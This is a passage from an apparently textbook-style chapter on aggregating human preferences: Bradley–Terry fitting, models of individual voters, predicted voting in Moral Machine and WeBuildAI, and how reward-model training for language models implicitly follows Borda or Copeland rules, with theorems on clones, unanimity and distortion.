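If A had won all 50 of its comparisons, raising its strength would always make the data more probable, so the best estimate would be infinite. The same happens when the responses in one group win every comparison with those in another. If annotators never compared responses across the two groups, any gap in strength between the groups would fit the data equally well.

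The general condition for a finite and unique estimate is that a chain of wins leads from every alternative to every other. In the example, C beat B and B beat A, so a chain leads from C to A even if C never beat A directly. Newman had to remove three monkeys from a dataset on dominance, leaving 63, because they broke this condition.

Preference data for language models routinely violate the condition for finite Bradley–Terry scores. If one annotator ranks nine responses to a prompt, the top response never loses and the bottom one never wins, so fitting a separate score to each response gives no finite estimates. Responses to different prompts are usually not compared at all. A reward model can still score all of them because it uses the same network weights for every prompt, so training on one comparison also changes its predictions about others. The scores therefore depend partly on which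 responses the network treats as similar.

*Regularisation* is the usual remedy for extreme estimates. It adds a penalty for large scores or, equivalently, a prior belief that they are unlikely. Newman's version assumes that, before any data, an alternative's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving each alternative two imaginary comparisons with an average opponent, one won and one lost, so both chains of wins exist for every alternative.

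| Real comparisons won against an average opponent | Estimate without regularisation | Estimate with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 86% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 98% |

In the three-response example, the imaginary comparisons lower A's chance of beating C only from 81 to 80 per cent. Regularisation matters most where data are scarce, and estimates there depend heavily on the prior. A developer who wants to know whether people like a rarely compared response needs more comparisons of it.

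### Models for people who differ

A single set of scores describes one typical annotator. A *mixture model* instead assumes $K$ groups, each with its own scores. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the population, the probability of everything person $i$ answered is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{c} P_k(\text{answer } c),$$

where the product runs over that person's comparisons. The usual fitting method, expectation–maximisation, alternates between two steps. It first calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group, given the current scores. Then it refits each group's scores, counting each person's answers in proportion to those probabilities.

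In the divided population from the discussion of questions, half the people favoured caution and everyone chose their favoured kind of response 90 per cent of the time. Someone who picks the cautious response once therefore has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the cautious group. After a second cautious choice, the probability rises to $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or 99 per cent. If the second choice is not cautious, it returns to 50 per cent. Expectation–maximisation can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so analysts run it from several starting points. They usually choose $K$ by testing which value best predicts answers left out of the fitting.

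A per-person model goes further and gives everybody their own preferences. To predict votes on new alternatives, it describes each alternative by a list of features $x$ and each voter by a list of weights $\theta_i$, so that the alternative's score for that voter is $\theta_i \cdot x$. With Thurstone's noise, voter $i$ prefers $x$ to $z$ with probability

$$\Phi\big(\theta_i \cdot (x-z)\big).$$

The weights are easy to compute because the log-likelihood is concave, so a method that keeps increasing it will reach the maximum if there is one. The harder problem is that each voter answers few questions. One remedy is to assume that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, which pulls each estimate towards the average, much as multilevel regression does for small groups. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, later work by Kim and co-authors predicted comparisons more accurately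 this way. However, this assumption makes people with unusual views look more typical than they are, especially if they answered few questions.

The features can also come from the votes themselves. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes the model behind Community Notes, a system in which social media users rate notes that correct or add context to posts. Person $i$'s rating of note $j$ is

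$$r_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + p_i \cdot q_j + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how generously the person rates, and $b_j$ is how good the note is. The term $p_i \cdot q_j$ measures how well the note suits the person's outlook, and the algorithm learns both vectors from the ratings. Suppose $\mu$ and $a_i$ are zero, $b_j$ is 0.3, and outlook adds 0.4 for one political camp and subtracts 0.4 for the other. If 90% of the raters come from the first camp, the note's average rating is 0.62, although its quality is 0.3. The model separates the note's quality from the effect of outlook if enough people from both camps have rated enough of the same notes.

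### How a poor fit shows

The simplest check compares the model's predictions with the results. In the three-response example, the model predicts that A beats B 29.9 times, and A actually won 30 times. The other two errors are just as small, so one score per response describes these data well.

The judgments of the hundred annotators who compared the assisted-dying responses are harder to fit. The best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 48.7 per cent of the time, A beats C 55.3 per cent and B beats C 56.7 per cent. Each prediction is off by 3.3 points, which is enough to make the predicted winner between A and B wrong. Yet if a separate hundred people had judged each pair, the chi-squared statistic would be only 1.3 on one degree of freedom, well within chance. It would take nearly 300 people per pair to detect the misfit.

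A model can also match every pairwise percentage and still be wrong about what individual people prefer, as a single Bradley–Terry model with equal scores would be for the divided population. Developers should therefore check predictions for each person and group, on answers left out of the fitting.

Even then, a model can predict individual votes with good average accuracy and still distort the overall result. Suppose that 60 of 100 people support a proposal. One model predicts that everybody supports it, while another predicts each person's vote with a 60 per cent chance of being right. Both get 60 votes right on average, but the first predicts 100 per cent support and the second about 52 per cent. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among models that predict missing votes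 for platforms such as Polis, where models with comparable accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion. Accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model whose predictions will go into a voting rule.

### From a fitted model to a decision

Once a system has a model of each voter's preferences, it can hold a vote on a case that no voter has seen. In an invented example, a food donation could go to one of three pantries. Pantry D is 2 miles away and last received food 5 days ago, pantry E is 6 miles away and has waited 20 days, and pantry F is 10 miles away and has waited 30 days. The system has already estimated each voter's weight per mile and weight per day from earlier comparisons.

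| Voter | Per mile | Per day | Score of D | Score of E | Score of F | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer driver | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.75 | −2.0 | −3.5 | D, E, F |
| Recipient | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | F, E, D |
| Manager | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | E, F, D |

The Borda rule gives E 4 points, F 3 and D 2, so the food goes to E. The ranking does not show how certain each prediction is. The manager's scores for E and F differ by only 0.2, so under Thurstone's model the chance that she would choose E over F if asked is only 58 per cent.

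Noothigattu and colleagues first presented the Moral Machine system, an early large-scale attempt to model voters' preferences, in 2017. Visitors to the website judged 13 dilemmas per session, each a choice between two groups of possible victims. The team described every outcome by 23 features, including the numbers of 20 types of character, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The team then fitted a Thurstone model to each of the 1.3 million voters.

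A car with failed brakes must decide too quickly to consult 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights into one summary model. After that step, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. They prove that the outcome with the highest score in such a model wins, or ties for the win, under any rule that is monotonic and treats all voters and all outcomes alike, including plurality, Borda and Copeland. This holds because a ranking that places the higher-scoring of two outcomes above the other is at least as likely as the same ranking with those two swapped.

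The theorem makes choosing a voting rule look easier than it is, because averaging the voters' weights has already settled their disagreements. Suppose 60 per cent of voters score one outcome 1 point above another, and the other 40 per cent score it 2 points below. The first outcome would win about 51 per cent of the votes, but its average score is 0.2 points lower, so the second wins under the summary model. Under Thurstone's model, larger weights mean more consistent answers, so averaging gives more influence to people who answered consistently.

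In practice the two methods rarely disagreed. On 3,000 test cases, the summary model picked the same winner as a Borda vote among samples from the individual models in 98.2 per cent of cases with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten. But this only compares predictions with each other, and the team could not check what the real voters would have chosen. Its simulations suggest that the individual models were weak. With ten features and 20 simulated voters, the method picked the right winner 84 per cent of the time when each voter answered 30 comparisons, and 92 per cent when each answered 100. With twenty features, the figures fell to 75 and 88 per cent. The real voters answered only about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the number of weights to estimate, so many sets of weights would have fitted a person's answers perfectly.

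**WeBuildAI** (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used far fewer voters and asked much more of them. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees helped build models of their own views. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, each based on seven features such as distance and the time since the last donation. The models predicted comparisons with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. For each donation, the models ranked hundreds of possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings into recommendations for the charity's staff. The stakeholders decided how much weight to give each of the four groups.

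In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants also trusted it and thought it fair, and the process revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. However, the test can't show how staff, donors and recipients would react to the new choices. Lee and colleagues also caution that the method of building a model may influence the beliefs it records.

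Later work has changed how such models learn and whom they replace. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes stand-ins for people who miss some votes in a series. The method learns each absent voter's weights from the options they approved in the past, so they don't have to answer separate comparisons. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* replaces hand-picked features with text. Its models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are meant as personal "digital twins" that could represent a voter on many proposals. These language models are now old, but a newer model can still misjudge the public badly, as Pew found with simulated respondents.

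### Why Borda withstands prediction errors

WeBuildAI's designers had to choose a voting rule because they kept the individual models separate. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which rules are likely to give the same result on predicted votes as on true ones. They assume that each voter has their own true ranking and that the predicted ranking is a noisy copy of it, with errors that follow the Mallows model. This is a more natural use of Mallows than the search for one correct answer, because a system trained on pairwise comparisons does make its errors pair by pair.

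Let $\gamma > 1/2$ be the chance that a prediction correctly orders a voter's favourite and the alternative that the voter ranks $\kappa$-th. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a constant $T$, which depends only on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, with the following property. If two alternatives' true Borda scores, averaged over $n$ voters, differ by at least $2T\kappa\log\kappa$, then the predicted votes put them in the right order with probability at least

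$$1-\varepsilon^n.$$

The proof uses the fact that Mallows errors rarely move an alternative far. If predictions order neighbouring alternatives correctly 80 per cent of the time, the chance that an alternative lands three or more places too low is at most 2.1 per cent, and this bound shrinks by a factor of four with each further place. An alternative's average position over many voters is therefore very unlikely to move far. Two alternatives can swap only if at least one of their averages moves by at least half the gap between them.

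Kahng and colleagues prove that no such guarantee holds for any rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form a complete ranking, which includes Kemeny, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze. In an illustrative version of their counterexample, 100 voters rank 40 alternatives. 55 voters rank X first and Y second, and 45 rank Y first and X last, so X beats Y by 55 to 45. If predictions order adjacent alternatives correctly 80 per cent of the time, only about 44 of the 55 predicted rankings still put X above Y. The other 45 voters rank X and Y so far apart that their predictions almost never reverse them. Y therefore wins the predicted vote by about 56 to 44, and adding voters in the same proportions makes this wrong result more certain.

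When a prediction swaps two neighbours in a voter's ranking, Borda treats the error as a loss of one place, whereas a majority count treats it as a whole lost vote. In this example X has 2,145 Borda points and Y has 3,845, and the prediction errors barely change the gap. The theorem compares each rule's result on predicted votes with the same rule's result on true votes, so it shows that Borda is stable, not that its winner is the right one. Borda ranks Y above X even with perfect predictions, so someone who thinks X should win because most voters prefer it would still consider the result wrong.

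The counterexample is also an unusually unfavourable case for majority rules. In simulations with 100 voters and ten candidates, *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) found that Copeland and Borda were the most robust rules when votes clustered around a single ranking, ahead of Bucklin, single transferable vote and plurality. In Kahng and colleagues' simulations, with 100 voters and 40 alternatives, Borda never put a pair in the wrong order when votes clustered in the same way and predictions ordered neighbouring alternatives correctly at least 77 per cent of the time.

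The choice between Borda and Copeland matters most when one large group ranks two options close together and another ranks them far apart. No voting rule can correct errors that all the voters' models share. If every model lacks the same feature, for example, all the predictions can be wrong in the same direction.

### Objections to predicted votes

The first objection concerns consent. The Moral Machine's creators built it to study how people judge such dilemmas, and people who answered its questions did not thereby agree to let a model vote for them in life-and-death decisions. *Aggregation* describes Helen Nissenbaum's view of privacy, on which using personal information can be wrong even with consent if the use breaks the norms of the setting where the person gave it. WeBuildAI largely meets the objection because its participants knew what their models were for and helped to build them.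 A developer could do the same for annotators by telling them which decisions their models will influence and letting them withdraw. These steps would protect the people who vote, but not others affected by the decisions.

Survey answers may also be too shallow to serve as votes. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but argue that much of this noise cancels out in the aggregate. Independent mistakes can cancel out this way, but errors that people share do not. *Aggregation* gives the example of doctors, who prescribe differently as they tire over the day. A model fitted to their afternoon decisions would include the effects of fatigue in its estimate of their preferences. The objection applies less to the food charity's stakeholders, who knew the subject and answered carefully.

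Even careful voters can disagree only about the features that the designers include in the questions. The Moral Machine included the victims' gender and profession, which many people think should not count, but omitted the probability and severity of injury, which surely should.

Finally, a fitted model can go out of date because people change their minds. Suppose a model predicts 90 per cent of a voter's comparisons correctly, and the voter later reverses one answer in ten, regardless of whether the model had it right. Accuracy falls to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82 per cent. Asking each person a few new questions every year would reveal the decline, and refitting the model would correct it. Election results can also go out of date between polling days, but voters know when the next election is.

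Voters may also deliberately change their answers once they know that a model will vote for them. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the Moral Machine theory to more ways of learning preferences, but leaves open how to stop people from gaining by lying or voting several times. Until someone solves that problem, the safest use of predicted votes is the food charity's, which produces a recommendation that a person can inspect and reject. Staff there can click on a recommendation to see its average ranking by each stakeholder group and the features that made it stand out.

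## The voting rule inside reward-model training

WeBuildAI's designers chose the Borda rule, but developers who train a reward model usually get something close to it by default. A short proof shows why this happens and under what conditions.

### Why the fitted scores follow Borda

Take a single prompt, and suppose that both responses in each comparison come independently from a distribution $D$, such as the starting model's output. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, counted as one half when $y$ and $z$ are the same response. The Borda score of $y$ is its average share against a random opponent:

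$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

Suppose also that comparisons are unlimited and that every response can have any score. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

**Set the derivative to zero.** The score $r(y)$ appears in the terms where $y$ wins and in those where it loses. Since $P(y \succ z)$ and $P(z \succ y)$ add up to 1, these terms combine into

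$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero, so predicted and actual win rates are equal, as in Zermelo's procedure:

$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

Let $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$. This function is the same for every response and is strictly increasing in $t$. Since $B(y) = f(r(y))$, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

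In the running example, with the three responses equally common, the Borda scores are 0.513 for A, 0.527 for B and 0.460 for C. The fitted scores are about 0.05, 0.11 and −0.16. Both sets of scores rank B above A, which explains why the fitted model predicted the wrong winner between them.

Training a policy on these scores can turn the small gap into a large one. When annotators compared only A and B, a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.02$ gave a policy that chose A 98 per cent of the time. If C is added to the comparisons, the result can change even though every annotator's preference between A and B stays the same. When the starting model produces all three responses equally often, the same penalty weight gives a policy that chooses B 94 per cent of the time and almost never chooses C.

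Borda can override a majority's first choice, as the earlier profile of 51 and 49 voters showed. It favours options that few people strongly dislike, which is a reasonable aim for a widely used assistant. Halpern and colleagues report a common criticism that it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Halpern and colleagues trace the theorem's history. Zermelo had the equation for $B(y)$ in 1929, and several others rediscovered it, but they all assumed that people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and co-authors stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in 2024. The proof above doesn't assume that the model is right, so the theorem also holds when people disagree in ways that no single set of scores can reproduce.

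The proof requires every response to face the same mix of opponents. If A mostly meets B while C mostly meets weaker responses, $f$ is no longer the same function for each of them, and the ranking can depart from Borda. Regularisation is less of a problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that when annotators compare every pair equally often, a penalty on large scores only adds a term to the right-hand side that increases with $r(y)$, so the ranking stays the same. The theorem describes a limiting case for real reward models, which are trained on few comparisons per prompt and can't set each score freely. The sections below on copies and shared parameters cover what happens short of that limit.

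### Majority labels and single labels

Some developers collect several votes on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. A 52 to 48 split then enters the data as if every voter had preferred the winner. Every $P(y \succ z)$ becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many pairwise votes it wins, and the fitted ranking is Copeland's instead of Borda's. Preparing the data this way can therefore change the voting rule even if the loss stays the same. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems use majority labels.

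With majority labels, A wins two contests in the running example, B wins one and C wins none. Without regularisation, A's score would be infinite because A never loses. The scores become finite when we add the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, with $\lambda = 0.1$, to the loss summed over the three pairs.

| Response | Fitted to the vote shares | Fitted to majority labels |
|---|---|---|
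| A | 0.05 | 1.76 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| C | −0.16 | −1.76 |

A now comes first, as the Condorcet winner should. But the model predicts that 85 per cent of people prefer A to B, when only 52 per cent do. A developer can't later use these scores to find out which questions divide people.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many of social choice theory's conditions. Usually only one person labels each comparison, so the observed share of labelers preferring either response is already 0 or 1. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one, and reproduces the whole majority ranking if the majorities form one. When a pair has several labels, they recommend fitting the model to the majority's choice, which gives the same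 guarantees.

The theorem holds for the labels, but a single label is a poor guide to what a majority wants. Suppose a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs in the running example.

| Result of the three labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| A wins both its contests | 27% |
| B wins both its contests | 29% |
| C wins both its contests | 19% |
| The labels form a cycle | 25% |

The reward model would correctly identify the winner among the labels, but that winner would be A only about a quarter of the time and B slightly more often. If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in the InstructGPT work, the "Condorcet winner" is that person's favourite.

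A network also learns from many prompts at once, so if it treats a thousand requests like the assisted-dying one as alike, it fits the average of their labels. Those averages are again about 52, 52 and 60 per cent, and the model ranks B first. Single labels therefore don't avoid Borda if the network generalises, which is why networks are used. Annotators' agreement on most ordinary tasks seems to explain RLHF's success better, since voting rules give similar results when people mostly agree.

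### Copies of a response

A language model often gives the same answer in different words. Suppose B appears in several versions so similar that annotators are evenly split between any two of them. The table shows the sum of each response's shares against all its opponents.

| Versions of B | A's total | Total for each version of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
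| 4 | 2.60 | 2.58 |

Each new version of B adds 0.52 to A's score but only 0.50 to the score of each existing version of B. With three versions of B, A and B tie, and with four, A wins. The reward model would then prefer A to every version of B because of how often the starting model happened to write B.

The general condition is easy to find. If $D(\mathrm{C})$ is the proportion of refusals among the responses that annotators compare, A's Borda score minus B's is

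$$0.02\,\big(1 - D(\mathrm{C})\big) - 0.08\,D(\mathrm{C}).$$

A wins when refusals (C) make up less than one fifth of the responses, and B wins when they make up more. B's advantage over A comes entirely from doing better against C, so it shrinks when annotators see C less often. Adding copies of A has the same effect as adding copies of B, because both make refusals rarer. Two companies with identical annotators could get opposite results because one company's starting model refuses more often.

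Someone who can add responses to a dataset could also use paraphrases to change the result on purpose. Developers can remove exact copies, but near-copies are harder to find. Majority labels prevent the problem in this example, because A beats every version of B, but they don't prevent it in general. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three tie under Copeland, but adding a second version of B gives A another win and puts A first.

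Procaccia and colleagues require stable scores as well as a stable winner. Adding a response very close to an existing one must leave all the existing scores nearly unchanged and give the two similar responses nearly equal scores. More precisely, for any tolerance $\delta$ there must be a distance $\varepsilon$, the same for every finite set of responses, such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes no score by more than $\delta$. They prove that the standard regularised loss does not meet this requirement.

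Their remedy gives less weight to responses in crowded areas. Imagine every possible response as a point in a space, such as the space of a text-embedding model, where similar texts lie close together. The weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. The new loss is

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

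If A, C and the group of four Bs each cover a third of the space, A and C each have weight 1/3 and each version of B has weight 1/12. The four versions together count as much as the single B did before, and B wins again. The method satisfies the definition as long as people's preferences change only gradually with distance.

Whether that assumption holds depends on the measure of distance. Two answers about a drug may differ by one digit in the dose and be very close in an embedding space, although any doctor would strongly prefer one of them. The weighted loss would then weight the dangerous answer as a near-copy of the safe one. A measure based on clinical meaning would separate them, but someone would have to build it.

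The choice of measure can also decide the winner. By the same reasoning as before, the weighted loss ranks A first if refusals cover less than a fifth of the space and B first if they cover more. Refusals tend to resemble each other, so they might well cover less. The weights therefore make the ranking depend on how much of the chosen space each kind of answer covers instead of how many copies the model wrote. This is still an improvement, because a developer can choose a measure openly and keep it fixed, whereas the number of copies changes with each new sample of responses.

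Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. They trained neural networks on two datasets, one of which contained extra near-copies of answers. The copies changed the standard reward model's scores much more than the weighted model's, which shows that clone sensitivity can occur in a trained network. How much it affects large reward models remains unknown.

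### How a reward model can overrule everybody

If a reward model can give every response its own score, it satisfies unanimity. When everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, anyone who prefers $z$ to a third response also prefers $y$ to that third response. So $y$ does at least as well as $z$ against every other response, has the higher Borda score, and gets the higher reward.

A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so it can violate unanimity. The simplest case is a *linear* reward model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, as the models of individual voters did, but uses one set of weights for everyone. Developers can build one by freezing a trained language model and fitting only a final layer of weights on top of its internal representation of each response.

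In this invented example, 100 annotators score responses on two features, detail and clarity. Eighty value both and give clarity three times the weight of detail. The other twenty dislike detail twice as much as they value clarity. Each annotator always picks the response they score higher.

| Response | Detail | Clarity | Score for the 80 | Score for the 20 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
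| Q | 2 | 1 | 5 | −1.5 | 1.70 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 1.18 |
| S | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 | −0.02 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All hundred annotators prefer S to T. But when every pair is compared equally often, weights of about 0.52 for detail and 0.65 for clarity minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, and they rank T above S. If each response had its own unconstrained score, S would be well ahead of T, because its shares against the other three responses add up to 1.4 and T's add up to 0.4.

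This happens because two weights have to fit six comparisons. To rank S above T, the weight on clarity must be more than twice the weight on detail. But Q and R differ only in detail, and 80 per cent of annotators prefer Q, so the fit needs a substantial weight on detail. Raising the weight on clarity to compensate would make the model overstate how many people prefer Q and R to T. Ranking S and T correctly would also barely reduce the loss, because their features are so similar. The loss on that pair is 0.703 with the fitted weights and would be 0.693 if S and T tied.

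Micha and six co-authors proved that this can happen with a broad class of losses, including the logistic loss of Bradley–Terry, the hinge loss and the exponential loss. Their example has two groups of voters and six responses. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reduce the number of responses to four in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. With two features, three responses that don't lie on a line are too few for such an example, because a linear reward can score them just as an unrestricted reward would.

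Hollender and Kraiczy also explain the mechanism with a single annotator. Suppose the weight vector must have length 1. The annotator gives detail half the weight of clarity and compares three responses with (detail, clarity) features of (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator prefers the third to the second. But the weights of length 1 that minimize the loss are about 0.998 for detail and 0.055 for clarity, which reverse that preference. Compared with the annotator's own weights, scaled to length 1, they raise the loss on that pair by 0.07 but lower it by 0.18 and 0.22 on the two pairs whose features differ more.

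Training does not usually fix the length of the weight vector, but disagreement among annotators limits it in a similar way. Large weights produce confident predictions, which increase the loss when annotators are split. Within that limit, the comparisons that are most common, or whose responses differ most, have the greatest influence on the direction of the weights, while a unanimous comparison between two similar responses may have very little.

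A more flexible network doesn't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. Their examples get bigger as the model does. For a polynomial of degree $d$ they use $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear model and 112 for degree ten. So some dataset causes a failure for any model size, but on a given dataset a large enough model can behave as if each response's score could be set independently. They conjecture that the result extends to deep networks and transformers.

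These are proofs about constructed examples, and neither paper shows a language-model company's reward model reversing a unanimous preference. Perfect agreement is also rare among many annotators. But Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the voters can be written principles, as in Constitutional AI. With two or three principles, unanimity is common. If the principles are helpfulness and non-toxicity, a failure would give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another, which is not a fair compromise between them.

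### Repairing the rule or the data

Micha and co-authors propose changing the rule. In the problem they call *linear social choice*, the rule takes voters' rankings and the features of each response, and must choose a collective ranking that some linear reward can produce. There may be no linear reward that produces the Borda ranking, so a developer can't simply calculate Borda scores and look for weights that match their order.

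Majority labels don't solve the problem either. Micha and co-authors prove that a linear rule can't guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority. Such a rule treats a vote of 100 to 0 the same as a vote of 51 to 49, so when it can't follow every majority, it may override a unanimous one.

Their own rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference and that some linear reward can produce. Of the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. A linear program can check at each step whether suitable weights exist. The rule guarantees unanimity. It also guarantees *pairwise majority consistency*, which means that if the majority preferences form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, the rule returns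 that ranking.

In the example, the rule ranks the responses Q, R, S, T, which preserves everyone's preference for S over T. But this ranking is the same as that of the 80 annotators who like detail. The other 20 rank Q last, and the result would not change if the split were 51 to 49. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore question whether pairwise majority consistency is desirable. When one group grows from just under half to just over half, the collective ranking has to switch from the other group's ranking to its own, even though a compromise might be better.

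The rule also works on complete rankings of a fixed list of responses, though its designers say it could use pairwise comparisons. It doesn't minimise a loss, so developers can't simply put it into the usual training of a large network. They could check a reward model's ranking of a small set of important responses against the rule's, but this wouldn't repair the model.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data instead. A comparison between two responses has a direction in feature space, which shows what is better about one of them, and a length, which shows by how much. For linear voters, only the direction affects the vote, but both affect the loss. They prove that if comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, the fitted linear reward respects unanimity, even on comparisons outside the data. The result requires at least two voters with different views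 and a loss that meets mild conditions, as the standard loss does.

Developers can easily make the differences in features equally long by dividing each one by its length before calculating the loss. In the example, this is enough to put S above T, because the difference between them becomes as long as the others and the unanimous vote has a much greater effect on the weights. Covering all directions evenly is harder, because a language model's responses vary a lot in some ways, such as word count, and very little in others. Developers would have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones, and in a space with thousands of features they could never cover every direction.

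Neither condition works reliably alone. Unanimity can fail when coverage is even but lengths are unequal, and pairwise majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold. The guarantee also applies only to linear rewards with fixed features, but developers often train the features too. In practice, developers can at least check which directions dominate their data and give more weight to unanimous comparisons between similar responses.

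### What a finer representation adds

A representation detailed enough to effectively give each response its own score restores unanimity, but it can also reveal cycles that a coarser representation would hide. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) separate the two effects in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

Let $p$ be the true share of people who prefer one response to another, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of $p$ over all pairs that the representation can't tell apart from this one. Let $q = \sigma(r(y)-r(z))$ be the reward model's prediction. The loss in excess of the lowest possible value, averaged over pairs, is exactly

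$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The first term measures what the representation fails to distinguish, and the second measures how far the remaining preferences are from any that a single score per response can express.

In their example, two thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If the representation doesn't distinguish the first from the third, the average share is 50 per cent in every contest and the cycle disappears. The embedding loss is then 0.038 and the agreement cost is zero. If the representation separates all three, the embedding loss is zero, but no reward can do better than scoring them equally, and the agreement cost is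 0.038. The finer representation describes the disagreement more accurately but doesn't help the reward model resolve it.

Dong and colleagues prove that, as a representation gets finer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and one on the agreement cost rises. They measured both terms on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues from the MT-Bench dataset. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

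A finer representation contains everything in a coarser one, so a reward model that is free to ignore the extra detail can do at least as well with it. If the total rises with a finer representation, cycles alone can't be the cause, and either the rewards are limited or the fit is imperfect. The theorem by Dong and colleagues does limit the rewards, allowing only those whose predictions are no more confident than the averaged preferences. The experiments therefore don't show that developers should choose coarser representations, but they do support measuring the agreement cost separately. When that cost is large, neither a bigger network nor more data will make a single score fit what people want.

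## Measuring how much welfare the result loses

A reward model can reproduce every vote share exactly and still favour the wrong response, because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not how much. Suppose that people choose between responses $y$ and $y'$ with Bradley–Terry noise, each according to their own utilities. For 40 per cent of them $y$ is worth 4 units more than $y'$, and for the other 60 per cent it is worth 2 units less. The share of votes for $y$ is

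$$0.4\,\sigma(4) + 0.6\,\sigma(-2) = 0.4(0.982) + 0.6(0.119) = 0.464,$$

so $y$ loses by 46 to 54. Yet average utility is $0.4(4) - 0.6(2) = 0.4$ units higher with $y$.

As in the earlier example of a 52 to 48 split, a population in which everyone slightly prefers $y'$ would produce the same votes, so win rates alone can't identify the response with the highest average utility.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone who gains 4 units already chooses $y$ 98 per cent of the time, so doubling the gain would add less than two percentage points. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises whenever choice probabilities are not a linear function of utility differences. If they were linear, preferences would count in proportion to their strength, and the vote share would reveal the average utility difference.

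Most of this research takes average utility as the target. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends that choice with a utilitarian theorem like Harsanyi's, but acknowledges that the theorem concerns utilities over lotteries, while its own utilities are for fixed responses. People who reject Harsanyi's premises will care less about the losses described here, but even they would probably worry about a method that achieves a small fraction of the average utility it could have.

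### Defining distortion

*Distortion* measures how large the loss can get. Scale utilities so that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and let $\bar u(\pi)$ be the average utility of policy $\pi$, over people and over the responses it produces. If a method $f$ turns unlimited comparisons into the policy $\pi_f$, its distortion is

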